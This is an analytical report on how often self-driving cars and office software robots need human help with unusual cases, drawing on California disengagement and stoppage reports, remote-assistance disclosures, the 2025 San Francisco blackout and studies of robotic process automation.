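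Hong and colleagues modelled how the disengagement rates of four companies changed between December 2017 and November 2019. In their model, a car's expected disengagements on a given day are the miles it drove multiplied by an underlying rate per mile, which can change over time. A company therefore does not appear to get worse just because it drives more.

The analysis used 479 disengagements over about 4.3 million miles. Waymo's underlying rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05, and the rate at Cruise, then its main rival, fell from 0.2 to 0.05. The rate at Pony AI, a smaller company, fell from 10 to 0.1, but this overstates the improvement, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6, or one every 1,700 miles, some 36 times its rate in 2025.

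The model does not include speed, road type or vehicle model, so either better software or a move to quieter roads would produce a falling curve.

### What the studies of causes found

The DMV did not supply a list of causes, so researchers each devised their own, as Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) point out in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

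Banerjee and colleagues (2018) matched keywords in the descriptions of 5,328 disengagements, from more than a million miles of driving, to sort them by cause. They attributed most to the machine-learning system's perception, decisions and control. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, caution that keyword matching can leave many reports without a category.

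Favarò and colleagues (2018) examined reports from September 2014 to January 2017 and found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Ward (2024) reports in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* that they also criticised the regulation's wording for making the data less clear and less useful. A driver who takes over in time can prevent an accident, so the low accident figure doesn't show that most takeovers were unnecessary.

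Zhang and colleagues analysed 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020. Three student workers marked the words that gave the cause in a sample of descriptions and assigned each cause to a category. The researchers then trained a language model to do this for the rest. They had already discarded descriptions of fewer than five words and everything from Apple and Uber, whose reports repeated the same text over and over. The paper breaks down 9,511 disengagements by cause and by who initiated them:

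| Cause | Initiated by the car | Initiated by the test driver | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 322 | 998 | 13.9% |
| Localisation and mapping | 106 | 221 | 3.4% |
| Planning | 775 | 1,423 | 23.1% |
| Control | 71 | 2,291 | 24.8% |
| General system faults | 429 | 560 | 10.4% |
| The test driver, such as discomfort | 0 | 1,534 | 16.1% |
| Other drivers and vehicles | 1 | 337 | 3.6% |
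| Environment | 38 | 185 | 2.3% |
| Other | 8 | 212 | 2.3% |

The first five rows are faults in the car's own system and make up 76% of the total. Test drivers initiated 82% of the disengagements, including nearly all those the paper attributes to control, the part of the system that carries out the planned steering and braking.

Boggs and colleagues (2020), who used reports up to November 2018, attributed an even larger share of takeovers to the system. According to Song and colleagues, that share was 89%, made up of planning (35%), hardware and software (26%), perception (21%) and control (7%).

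Ward's study covers 2023, when companies filed 6,584 reports. Many companies wrote their descriptions from templates, so there were only 312 distinct descriptions. Ward used software to sort these into eight clusters based on which words tended to appear together, then chose a name for each cluster by reading its most common words. The largest, with 54% of the reports, covers cars that departed from expected safe behaviour. Within it, 1,926 reports, or 29% of the year's total, describe a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movement.

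Ward's method loses some of the descriptions' meaning. In one of his examples, a driver took over in "non-inclement weather" on dry roads because the car was too close to the lane boundary. The software discarded "non-inclement" from the description, apparently because of the hyphen, but kept "weather". A cluster in which "weather" is common may therefore include many descriptions of clear days.

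### Unusual situations and ordinary faults

None of these studies coded whether a situation was new to the car. The closest substitute is the share of disengagements attributed to causes outside the car. Other drivers, other vehicles and the environment account for 5.9% in the figures from Zhang and colleagues. At most 11% remain in the figures from Boggs and colleagues after excluding system faults. Waymo attributed only one of its 63 disengagements in 2017 to "a recklessly behaving road user".

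The categories record which part of the system failed, not what the car was facing at the time, so we can't conclude from them that about nine takeovers in ten came from ordinary faults. Failing to recognise a sofa in the lane and failing to recognise a parked van would both be perception failures, though only the sofa is likely to be a new situation. External causes can also be familiar. Other drivers cut in every day, and rain is a familiar condition for a car that has driven through it for years.

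Companies also attribute disengagements to different causes. The Robot Report notes that Cruise attributed many of its 105 disengagements in 2017 to another "road user behaving poorly", a category Waymo hardly used. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where it said there were far more people, cars and cyclists. It probably did encounter more bad behaviour there, but the two companies may also have described similar events differently. If a cyclist swerves and the car brakes too late, one company can report a reckless cyclist and another a wrong prediction.

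Waymo's estimated rate of disengagements from unusual situations in 2025 varies about sevenfold, depending on whether perception and planning failures are counted as unusual situations. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the share of disengagements from unusual situations is 5.9% without those failures and 43% if all of them are counted. Applied to Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025, the lower share gives about ten, or one every 325,000 miles, and the higher share gives about 75, or one every 45,000 miles. Both rough estimates assume that Waymo's mix of causes in 2025 matched that of several companies in 2014 to 2020, which is doubtful.

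The studies do support a weaker claim, that many takeovers happened during manoeuvres every driver performs daily, such as turning, changing lanes and adjusting speed. A car can evidently need help often without meeting anything unusual, much like the order-processing programs that Strong and Miller studied.

### Why the rate is a poor measure of novelty

Because companies chose where to test, fewer disengagements could mean that a car had become able to handle more situations or that the company had tested it in easier places. A company's reported rate could also get worse while its service as a whole improved. When a company starts a commercial service in an area it knows well, the reports no longer include those miles, and its remaining tests may be concentrated in new areas or on new vehicles.

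Companies also had some say over which disengagements they reported. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed requiring reports of all disengagements except planned tests and arrivals at the edge of the permitted area, regardless of the crash risk predicted by later simulations. The agency said this would add events where a company decided after a simulation that the driver need not have intervened, so companies could evidently leave some of these out before. Two companies with the same cars, roads and drivers could therefore have reported different rates if one company's simulations predicted fewer crashes.

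The disengagement rate also depends on the test drivers. A nervous driver takes over when the car would have coped, which adds a disengagement even though the automation didn't fail. A trusting driver may miss a mistake that causes no harm, so that failure is never counted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the rate can fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car hasn't changed, and that companies can also change the threshold at which the car disengages. Research that Ward reviews on reports up to 2019 found that disengagements initiated by the car fell as companies gained experience, while those initiated by drivers stayed frequent.

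Even with perfect reporting, the takeover rate would not measure how often cars meet novel situations. As with the invoices, familiar faults recur until someone fixes them, and a car that handles a strange situation well generates no report.

The descriptions have too little detail to separate new kinds of events from repeated ones. A Good–Turing estimate that treats each distinct description in Ward's data as a kind would mostly measure how often companies write new templates, because when a company files a strange event under an old phrase, the event counts as a repeat. That estimate would put the chance that the next report is of a new kind at no more than 4.7%, since there are only 312 distinct descriptions and so at most 312 that appear just once.

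Ward also describes how Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios. They found the reports very repetitive and often too vague to reconstruct what had happened. Nobody can judge from such a vague report whether the situation was new.

### The 2026 rules

In April 2025 the DMV still planned to keep disengagement reports, but it wanted them monthly instead of yearly, with standard categories. The categories would have separated cases where the car detected its own anomalous behaviour from cases where the test driver judged it appropriate to take over. The agency said that the reports pointed to challenges in the driving environment and that it used them in discussions with companies.

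A year later the California DMV dropped them. It says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely these systems perform. Companies had argued that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, especially in testing, and that this need not indicate a failure. The DMV accepted the argument and noted that the industry collectively opposed expanding the reports.

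The companies' complaint dates back to at least early 2020, when Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, even though Waymo had one of the best rates in the state. The complaint is partly fair, because the rate counts takeovers made out of caution together with those caused by failures. But that was also a reason to improve the reports, and the categories the DMV proposed in 2025 would have partly separated the two.

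The main argument for the old series is that the public had nothing else like it. Hong and colleagues note that companies usually keep reliability data to themselves, and they chose the California reports because they were public. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, another reposted news article, describes the reports as the public's "best glimpse" into road testing, but warns that companies' leeway could make them misleading. The reports had a common legal definition and reporting year and a count of miles for every company, although the descriptions remained free text. Researchers could still study the same companies over several years, which they can't do with figures that each company selects for itself.

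The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, 2026. They replace disengagement reports with several narrower ones:

| Report | What companies must report | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and deployed Level 3 cars |
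| Immobilisations | A driverless vehicle gets stuck | Driverless tests and deployed driverless vehicles |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | All tests |
| Miles driven | Distance covered | All tests and deployed vehicles |

Companies must also report crashes to the DMV, and since July 2026 police have been able to issue notices when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), crash reporting began immediately, monthly reports on test vehicles began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due by September 30.

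The rules therefore cover commercial driverless service, which the old reports missed. It is less clear whether the new measures are better. San Francisco's transport agency supported the braking reports in a letter (SFMTA, 2025) but warned that a hard stop can reflect either excellent or unduly risky driving. It also objected to the 35 mph threshold because the largest share of the state's automated driving had taken place in San Francisco, where most streets are slower. The agency had also asked for mileage by county and large city, so that people could compare safety across driving environments, but the DMV did not add this.

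The system-failure reports are the most promising part for studying novelty. Companies must now assign each failure a cause from a common list that includes software, hardware, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, and construction. This should allow researchers to count, for example, the failures that happened around roadworks, although roadworks are a familiar kind of situation.

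However, the definition of a failure may leave out the most relevant cases. Suppose the driver of a test car takes over as it approaches a flooded street. Every sensor and program is working as designed, but the designers never considered floods. Under the old rule, this was a disengagement because safe driving required the driver to take control. Under the new rule, the company has to report it only if the system's inability to handle a flood counts as a malfunction or degradation.

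## Remote help and stopped vehicles in driverless fleets

A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so when its software has low confidence in what to do, the car sends a request to a remote assistant, who may be in another country. The rate of these requests would be better evidence of how often a commercial service needs people than disengagement reports were, because the reports left out most paid trips. Companies keep the rate secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from one company's statements in 2023, a Senate inquiry and a power cut in San Francisco.

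### How a request works

In February and March 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to the American senator Edward Markey, whose office published them together. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when human judgement helps. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if they could confidently proceed. Some requests aren't about driving, such as checks on whether a cabin is empty or clean. A request therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the automation broke down or met a novel case.

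Waymo's system passes each request to an available assistant qualified for that type of request. Zoox shows its assistants what the car's sensors pick up and what the car is about to do. Motional shows its assistants the feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but gives them no view of the cabin. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around the blockage.

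Remote assistants generally can't steer or brake, but Tesla's operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training.

The car's software then checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and it can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to reach the company's American centres and 0.25 seconds to reach the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work.

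If nobody answers a request for help, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car stays where it has stopped, and the company may send a crew. Waymo told the senator that its cars keep making their own driving decisions while they wait for an answer, and usually resolve the question themselves. But a car that requests confirmation at a dark traffic light waits there until an assistant has dealt with the request, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless passenger services. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had already written in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a car just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in Level 3, the level at which a car may still need a person to take over.

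The software's ability to reject bad advice has limits. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the danger is a cyclist in the suggested path, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. It is much less plausible when the software needs a person to interpret the scene, because it then has little basis for overruling the answer. The senator's office suggested a slow connection or an assistant without an American driving licence as possible causes, but had no evidence of either. A company that logged every answered request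 as resolved would have counted this one as a success.

### How often cars need help

Cruise is the only company that has confirmed a rate. In November 2023, after a newspaper report about its operations staff, its chief executive wrote that assistants were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban environments. A spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover that distance, so the two figures are consistent if sessions lasted between 24 seconds and a minute.

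Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each car needed help 2% to 4% of the time, an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

The rate doesn't show how often Cruise's cars were stuck. The spokesperson said cars often started a session before it was certain they would need help, for instance when construction blocked the planned path. Construction is also a familiar condition, so the rate measures novelty no better than the disengagement rate does. The data is three years old.

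Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for the current number of remote-help sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan. All seven withheld the rate. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets.

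Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its system performs, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. This is a good reason not to treat every request as a failure. If the cars resolved 95 of 100 requests themselves, counting all 100 would overstate the need for people twentyfold. But it doesn't justify withholding the number that assistants answered, or the share that changed the car's plan, which the senator had also requested.

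Only Motional gave figures on what the requests were about. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. If all other requests stayed equally common per mile, requests about obstacles fell by more than 99% and requests overall by almost 90%. Motional published no rates to check this assumption, and the falls would be smaller if other requests became more common. Still, the change is some evidence for the main reply to Koopman, that a general improvement can resolve many related rare cases at once.

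Figures in Waymo's letter imply an upper limit on how often its cars could receive remote help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 42.3 million seconds of attention a week, or about 10.6 seconds per mile. If every session took 30 seconds, there could be at most one every 2.8 miles.

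This is a calculated ceiling, not an estimate. It assumes that assistants are never idle, but they need slack for busy periods, and some of them spend time on collisions and calls with the police. If they spent 30% of their time on 30-second sessions, there would be one every 9.4 miles. The ceiling also depends on session length, ranging from one session every 0.9 miles if each lasts ten seconds to one every 5.7 miles if each lasts a minute. It applies only to requests that take up an assistant's time, so requests that cars resolve by themselves could be more frequent. Waymo's cars may need far less help than Cruise's did in 2023, but its staffing figures don't prove it.

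### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. At some of them, the cars first requested confirmation from a remote assistant.

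The sequence below comes from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
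| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation start to far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, the dispatcher is still on hold. |
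| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about self-driving cars than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, but the city found that first responders had moved cars in at least four incidents.

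KQED and the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) also describe more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but they mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. At most 829 cars can have stopped, averaging about two stops each.

The commission asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations beyond the two-minute threshold. At two minutes each, the stoppages would total 53 hours, so the true total must be higher. City officials also asked at a March 2026 hearing how long Waymo's cars had obstructed traffic, and SFCTA reports that the company declined to say. In one case in the city's records, a Waymo car held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

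Waymo cautioned that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights. Some were due to congestion or other drivers, and the company says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. It did not publish a figure for an ordinary Saturday, so it's unclear how unusual 1,593 stops were. The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. But its records cover only a small part of what happened, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and many people who came across a stopped car presumably didn't report it.

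Waymo's phone line for first responders was overwhelmed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

At a conference before the commission on January 9, 2026, Waymo claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data. It acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the stoppage figures three weeks later.

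### Why the average rate gave no warning

In its filing, Waymo calls the outage "a novel challenge". That is fair if a case means the whole fleet's operation that evening, but not if it means one car at one junction. Dark traffic lights were a familiar case with a prepared response, and Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The new element was the number of cars that met dark lights at the same time. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars themselves did not seem to have suffered a software failure, and he called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith describes the conditions as unusual but foreseeable.

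An average rate of requests would not have predicted the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required 30 seconds of an assistant's time, the total would have been 58 hours of work. Spread evenly over the six hours before Waymo suspended service, that would have occupied about ten people. If Waymo had close to the 70 assistants it reported two months later, it should have coped easily, even with the usual requests from other cities. Either the requests came in a burst, or they took much longer than 30 seconds each, or few of the assistants on duty had the right certification. Waymo described a "concentrated spike" in its blog post, which supports the first explanation.

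A burst of requests can cause long waits even when assistants are usually idle. Suppose a service has ten assistants who each handle one request a minute. It receives 2,880 requests a day, an average of two a minute, so the assistants are busy only 20% of the time. If the requests arrive independently, more than ten will need attention at once only about 0.0008% of the time. Now suppose the daily total stays the same, but 1,200 of the requests arrive within half an hour. Ignoring all other requests, the assistants answer 300 of them in that time, leaving 900 cars waiting when the burst ends. The last car waits an hour and a half.

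Real backlogs can be worse because a waiting car gets in the way of others. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so one delay could easily cause more. To clear such a jam, assistants may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

An office can usually leave unfamiliar invoices until the next day, but a car in the middle of a junction needs help at once. A company that bases its staffing on an average rate per mile will therefore have too few people when delays do the most damage.

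Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut. They may be of little use in an earthquake, which could trigger a burst of different requests, or in a mobile network failure, which could stop requests from getting through.

Cars that run the same software have the same weaknesses. In August 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept running into unexpected situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to intervene. A human driver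 who can't cope with construction zones takes one car off the freeway, but Waymo's trouble with this one familiar situation stopped its freeway service in every city at once.

### Stoppage reports

Companies that carry passengers in autonomous vehicles in California have had to report stopped cars to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) since 2025. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a *stoppage event* as one in which a car stays stopped for a minimum time and can't proceed without outside assistance, which includes remote advice. Ordinary stops, such as those at red lights, do not count.

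For stops of 30 seconds or more, companies report monthly figures for the whole fleet, such as the average time until the car moved again. For stops of two minutes or more, they must describe each event individually, including its time and place, how it ended and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a transit vehicle or an emergency crew. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had wanted to report only stops where staff had to retrieve the car. Under that proposal, Waymo would have reported about 64 events for the evening of the blackout instead of 1,593. San Francisco thought even a record of every call for remote assistance could be helpful.

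The public can see little of this for Waymo. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, a web page last updated in August 2026, lists confidentiality claims by Waymo for every quarterly report on its commercial service since spring 2022, all still under review. Meanwhile, the commission posts versions in which Waymo has redacted the disputed fields. Platform Aeronaut, a website that catalogues the files, shows that Waymo's public list of individual stoppages for the first quarter of 2026 has one row, while its trip files have more than 4.1 million. The list for the last quarter of 2025 also has one row, even though that quarter includes the blackout, so the number of rows can't be the real number of stoppages.

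This leaves a large gap, because Waymo completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). The problem also predates the stoppage reports. In 2023, Cruise redacted how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023).

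Zoox's files are more informative. For the second quarter of 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists 935 rows of individual stoppages for Zoox's driverless cars and 671 for its cars with a safety driver. Together the cars made 36,451 trips and drove between 181,000 and 197,000 miles, depending on which published total is right. If each row is one stoppage, there was one about every 23 trips, or every 113 to 123 miles. Zoox's test cars went about 500 times as far between disengagements in 2025, so the rate depends heavily on which event is counted.

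Zoox's overall rate also hides a large difference between its two kinds of service. The driverless files have one stoppage row for every 54 trip rows, but the files for cars with a safety driver have seven stoppage rows for every eight trip rows. Zoox may be using safety drivers in areas that its cars don't yet handle well. Those cars may also spend more time driving without passengers, when they can get stuck without adding to the number of trips.

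Even complete stoppage reports would not be enough to calculate the novelty rate because, like the disengagement reports, they don't record whether a situation was new. The commission wanted to monitor the causes of stoppages, but its decision does not list cause among the minimum fields. An analyst would also have to group stops that share a cause, since otherwise a single power cut could count as more than a thousand events.

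## Software robots and straight-through processing in offices

When office automation can't handle an item, the item waits in a queue until somebody deals with it, much like a stopped robotaxi. Many offices use *software robots* to move information between systems that aren't directly connected. These programs operate other programs through their screens, as an employee would, and their use is called robotic process automation, or RPA. A robot's log can show how many cases it finished, but companies rarely publish these logs, and the few published figures mostly leave out why the other cases failed.

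### How a robot works and why it stops

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a robot for a Brazilian breast specialist who had been downloading her patients' scan reports by hand from a laboratory's website. The robot reads a spreadsheet of patients whose reports are still missing and logs in to the website once. For each patient, it searches by name and looks for examinations from 2024 or 2025 with words such as "mammography" in the title. It opens each one, checks the text for phrases that mark a different kind of document, saves the report and updates the spreadsheet.

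Programmers specify all of these steps in advance, including which box to type in and which words to look for. They can also specify fallbacks. The laboratory's website delivers reports in several ways, so the robot has four methods of saving one and tries them in order until one works. A report that needs the fourth method is an exception, but it doesn't stop the automation.

A robot can stop because a case falls outside its rules. Průcha (2023), in *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, mentions payments in a currency other than the default. If the designers never considered foreign currencies, the first such payment is a novel case.

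A robot can also stop because a screen or system has changed. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital whose robot handled two billing tasks for one insurer and one department. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the robot, even when the billing work had not changed.

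Bad input data is another common cause. The consulting firm EY describes an investment bank whose robot emailed trade confirmations to customers at the end of each day. The robot hung because fields that should have held email addresses were empty. Blank fields are a familiar problem, but nobody had properly tested the robot on them.

Only the foreign payment is a novel case, and it may well be the rarest kind of entry in a robot's log. If a robot processes 200 claims a day and a website update stops it for two days, that one change adds 400 failures to the log, even if none of the claims is novel.

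It isn't always clear whether a case is novel or just has bad data. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and the robot can no longer find the total, the first redesigned invoice counts as novel only if the new layout needs new handling.

The hospital eventually built a direct connection between its robot and the other software to make the robot more reliable. *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation* (Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel, 2024) quotes a consultant who prefers such connections because they don't change when the screen does. A direct connection can therefore greatly reduce breakdowns without changing the novelty rate.

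### Success rates of individual robots

Průcha's study is the closest thing to a published set of robot logs. It covers twelve robots, ten in banking and two in human resources, and gives each one's success rate, the share of cases it processed successfully. It also measures how much each robot's processing time varied between cases. The table shows this as the average distance from the robot's mean time, divided by that mean, so 0.5 means that times differed from the mean by 50% on average. Outliers are cases whose times were far outside the robot's normal range.

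| Robot's work | Cases | Success rate | Variation in processing time | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 400 | 100% | 0.24 | 0% |
| Banking | 310 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.9% |
| Banking | 90 | 99% | 0.11 | 18.0% |
| Banking | 440 | 96% | 0.12 | 8.2% |
| Banking | 1,650 | 94% | 0.20 | 7.6% |
| Banking | 150 | 93% | 0.26 | 4.8% |
| Banking | 450 | 91% | 0.36 | 27.7% |
| Human resources | 380 | 82% | 0.21 | 17.6% |
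| Human resources | 420 | 69% | 0.34 | 25.2% |
| Banking | 90 | 57% | 0.50 | 9.5% |
| Banking | 90 | 19% | 0.51 | 7.1% |
| Banking | 1,000 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Robots whose processing times varied more tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.91. Without the worst robot, the correlation is still about −0.83. The share of outliers had a correlation of only 0.19 with success. Průcha concludes that managers with a hundred or more robots could use variation in processing time to find the ones that need repair.

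That seems reasonable as a warning sign, but the study doesn't establish that variation causes failure. A case that fails on the first screen ends early, and one that fails after several retries ends late, so failures can produce the variation. With only twelve robots, it's also hard to separate any effect of variation from the effect of the robots' age. According to Průcha, the robots that worked perfectly had been running for over two years, while the problematic ones had just gone live.

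Together the robots succeeded in about 74% of some 5,500 cases, but one robot accounted for two thirds of the failures. The median robot succeeded in 92% of cases. Průcha deliberately chose two robots that worked perfectly and ten that he calls very problematic, so neither number is an industry average. At least five of those ten still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The study also doesn't break down failures by cause, and a non-disclosure agreement kept Průcha from describing the processes in more detail. The worst robot failed about 950 times in 1,000 cases, and a few recurring faults are a much more likely cause than novelty. If novelty were the cause, nearly every case would have been of a new kind, and nobody would have chosen that process for a robot.

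Wornow and colleagues give a rare account of how one robot's accuracy changed over time. They interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large business-to-business company that used a robot to process invoices. The robot was 60% accurate after a year of development and reached 95% after six more months of work.

Most of the early failures probably came from recurring problems that the company could fix one by one, although the speed of this improvement is only weak evidence for that. Failures fell from 40% to 5%, an eighth of the original rate. If they had all been novel invoices from a heavy tail in which the *k*th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the designers would have needed about 64 times as many invoices as they had already seen to achieve that drop. That is hard to believe after a year of preparation, unless they had looked at very few invoices. The evidence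 is weak because the two figures come from an interview, and the paper doesn't define "accurate", which could refer to whole invoices or to single fields.

The company still assigned two full-time employees to watch the robot, because a wrongly processed invoice could cost it tens of thousands of dollars. They fixed faults, inspected the output and added new input formats. An outside firm also checked batches of invoices by hand. Wornow and colleagues don't report how many new formats the employees added, which would have been close to a direct measure of novelty.

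Neither the company nor the hospital extended its robots to more work. Only about half of the tasks the company wanted to automate seemed feasible. Published success rates therefore come from the more regular office work, and novel cases may be more common in the tasks that companies left to people. Wornow and colleagues had a reason to stress the robots' weaknesses, since their paper proposes an AI system to replace the robots.

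### A robot and an agent on the same cases

Schulz and colleagues know the right answer for every examination on the laboratory's website, so their experiment shows more than a log would. They ran their robot on 69 patients, and again on the same patients a week later. They did the same with an AI agent that had plain-English instructions and chose for itself where to click. The figures below combine the two rounds.

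| | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports collected | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| Documents wrongly collected | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The robot had a 100% success rate for logging in, finding patients and downloading their reports, but it also collected five documents it shouldn't have. Web pages can contain several frames, each with its own content, and the robot took the largest one, which wasn't always the report. Sometimes it also tried to read a frame before it had finished loading. These failures were silent because the robot completed every step, so nothing triggered a stop. They were unrelated to unusual patients, and they did not recur in later tests after the researchers corrected how the robot chose a frame.

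The 100% figures leave out four patients whom neither system could find because they had no active registration with the laboratory. Schulz and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the data and divide by the other 65 patients, which is fair for comparing the two systems. But someone at the clinic would still have had to find out why four reports were missing, so for planning staff time, the robot found 94% of patients (65 of 69).

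The agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second, even though the patients and the website's layout were the same. It learned nothing between rounds, so novelty can't explain the difference, and at least some of its failures came from its own inconsistency. The paper also reports a score of 100% for downloading every report a patient should have, which is hard to reconcile with the five missed reports. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model from 2025, so its error rate is weak evidence of what stronger agents can do.

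This experiment can't show whether an agent copes better when a website changes, because the layout stayed the same throughout. It is also too small to rule out novel cases, since even if none of the 69 patients was one, the true rate could be as high as 4.3% by the rule of three.

### What consultants say goes wrong

In the summer of 2021, Kraus and colleagues held interviews of 29 to 86 minutes with six consultants who had worked on robot projects. They sorted the problems the consultants described into 16 types, several of which match the causes of stoppages above, including changes to software, changes in the source data and poor handling of errors. One consultant warned that adapting a robot to changing data can take so much time that the project no longer pays. The consultant added that even a minor change to an external website's code can stop a robot from working properly.

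None of the 16 types is an unforeseen case, although incomplete analysis of the process comes close, since it can leave kinds of case out of the rules. Novel cases may be a minor problem in practice, or their absence may reflect whom the researchers asked. Five of the six people were external consultants, who may have left for another client before a rare case turned up. The study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because it reports no frequencies.

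### The claim that 30% to 50% of projects fail

The best-known number about software robots comes from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a paper for financial companies. EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". It also explained that companies often called it in after their first attempt had failed, so it saw an unusual number of failures. The paper doesn't give the number of projects, the period, or the definition of failure.

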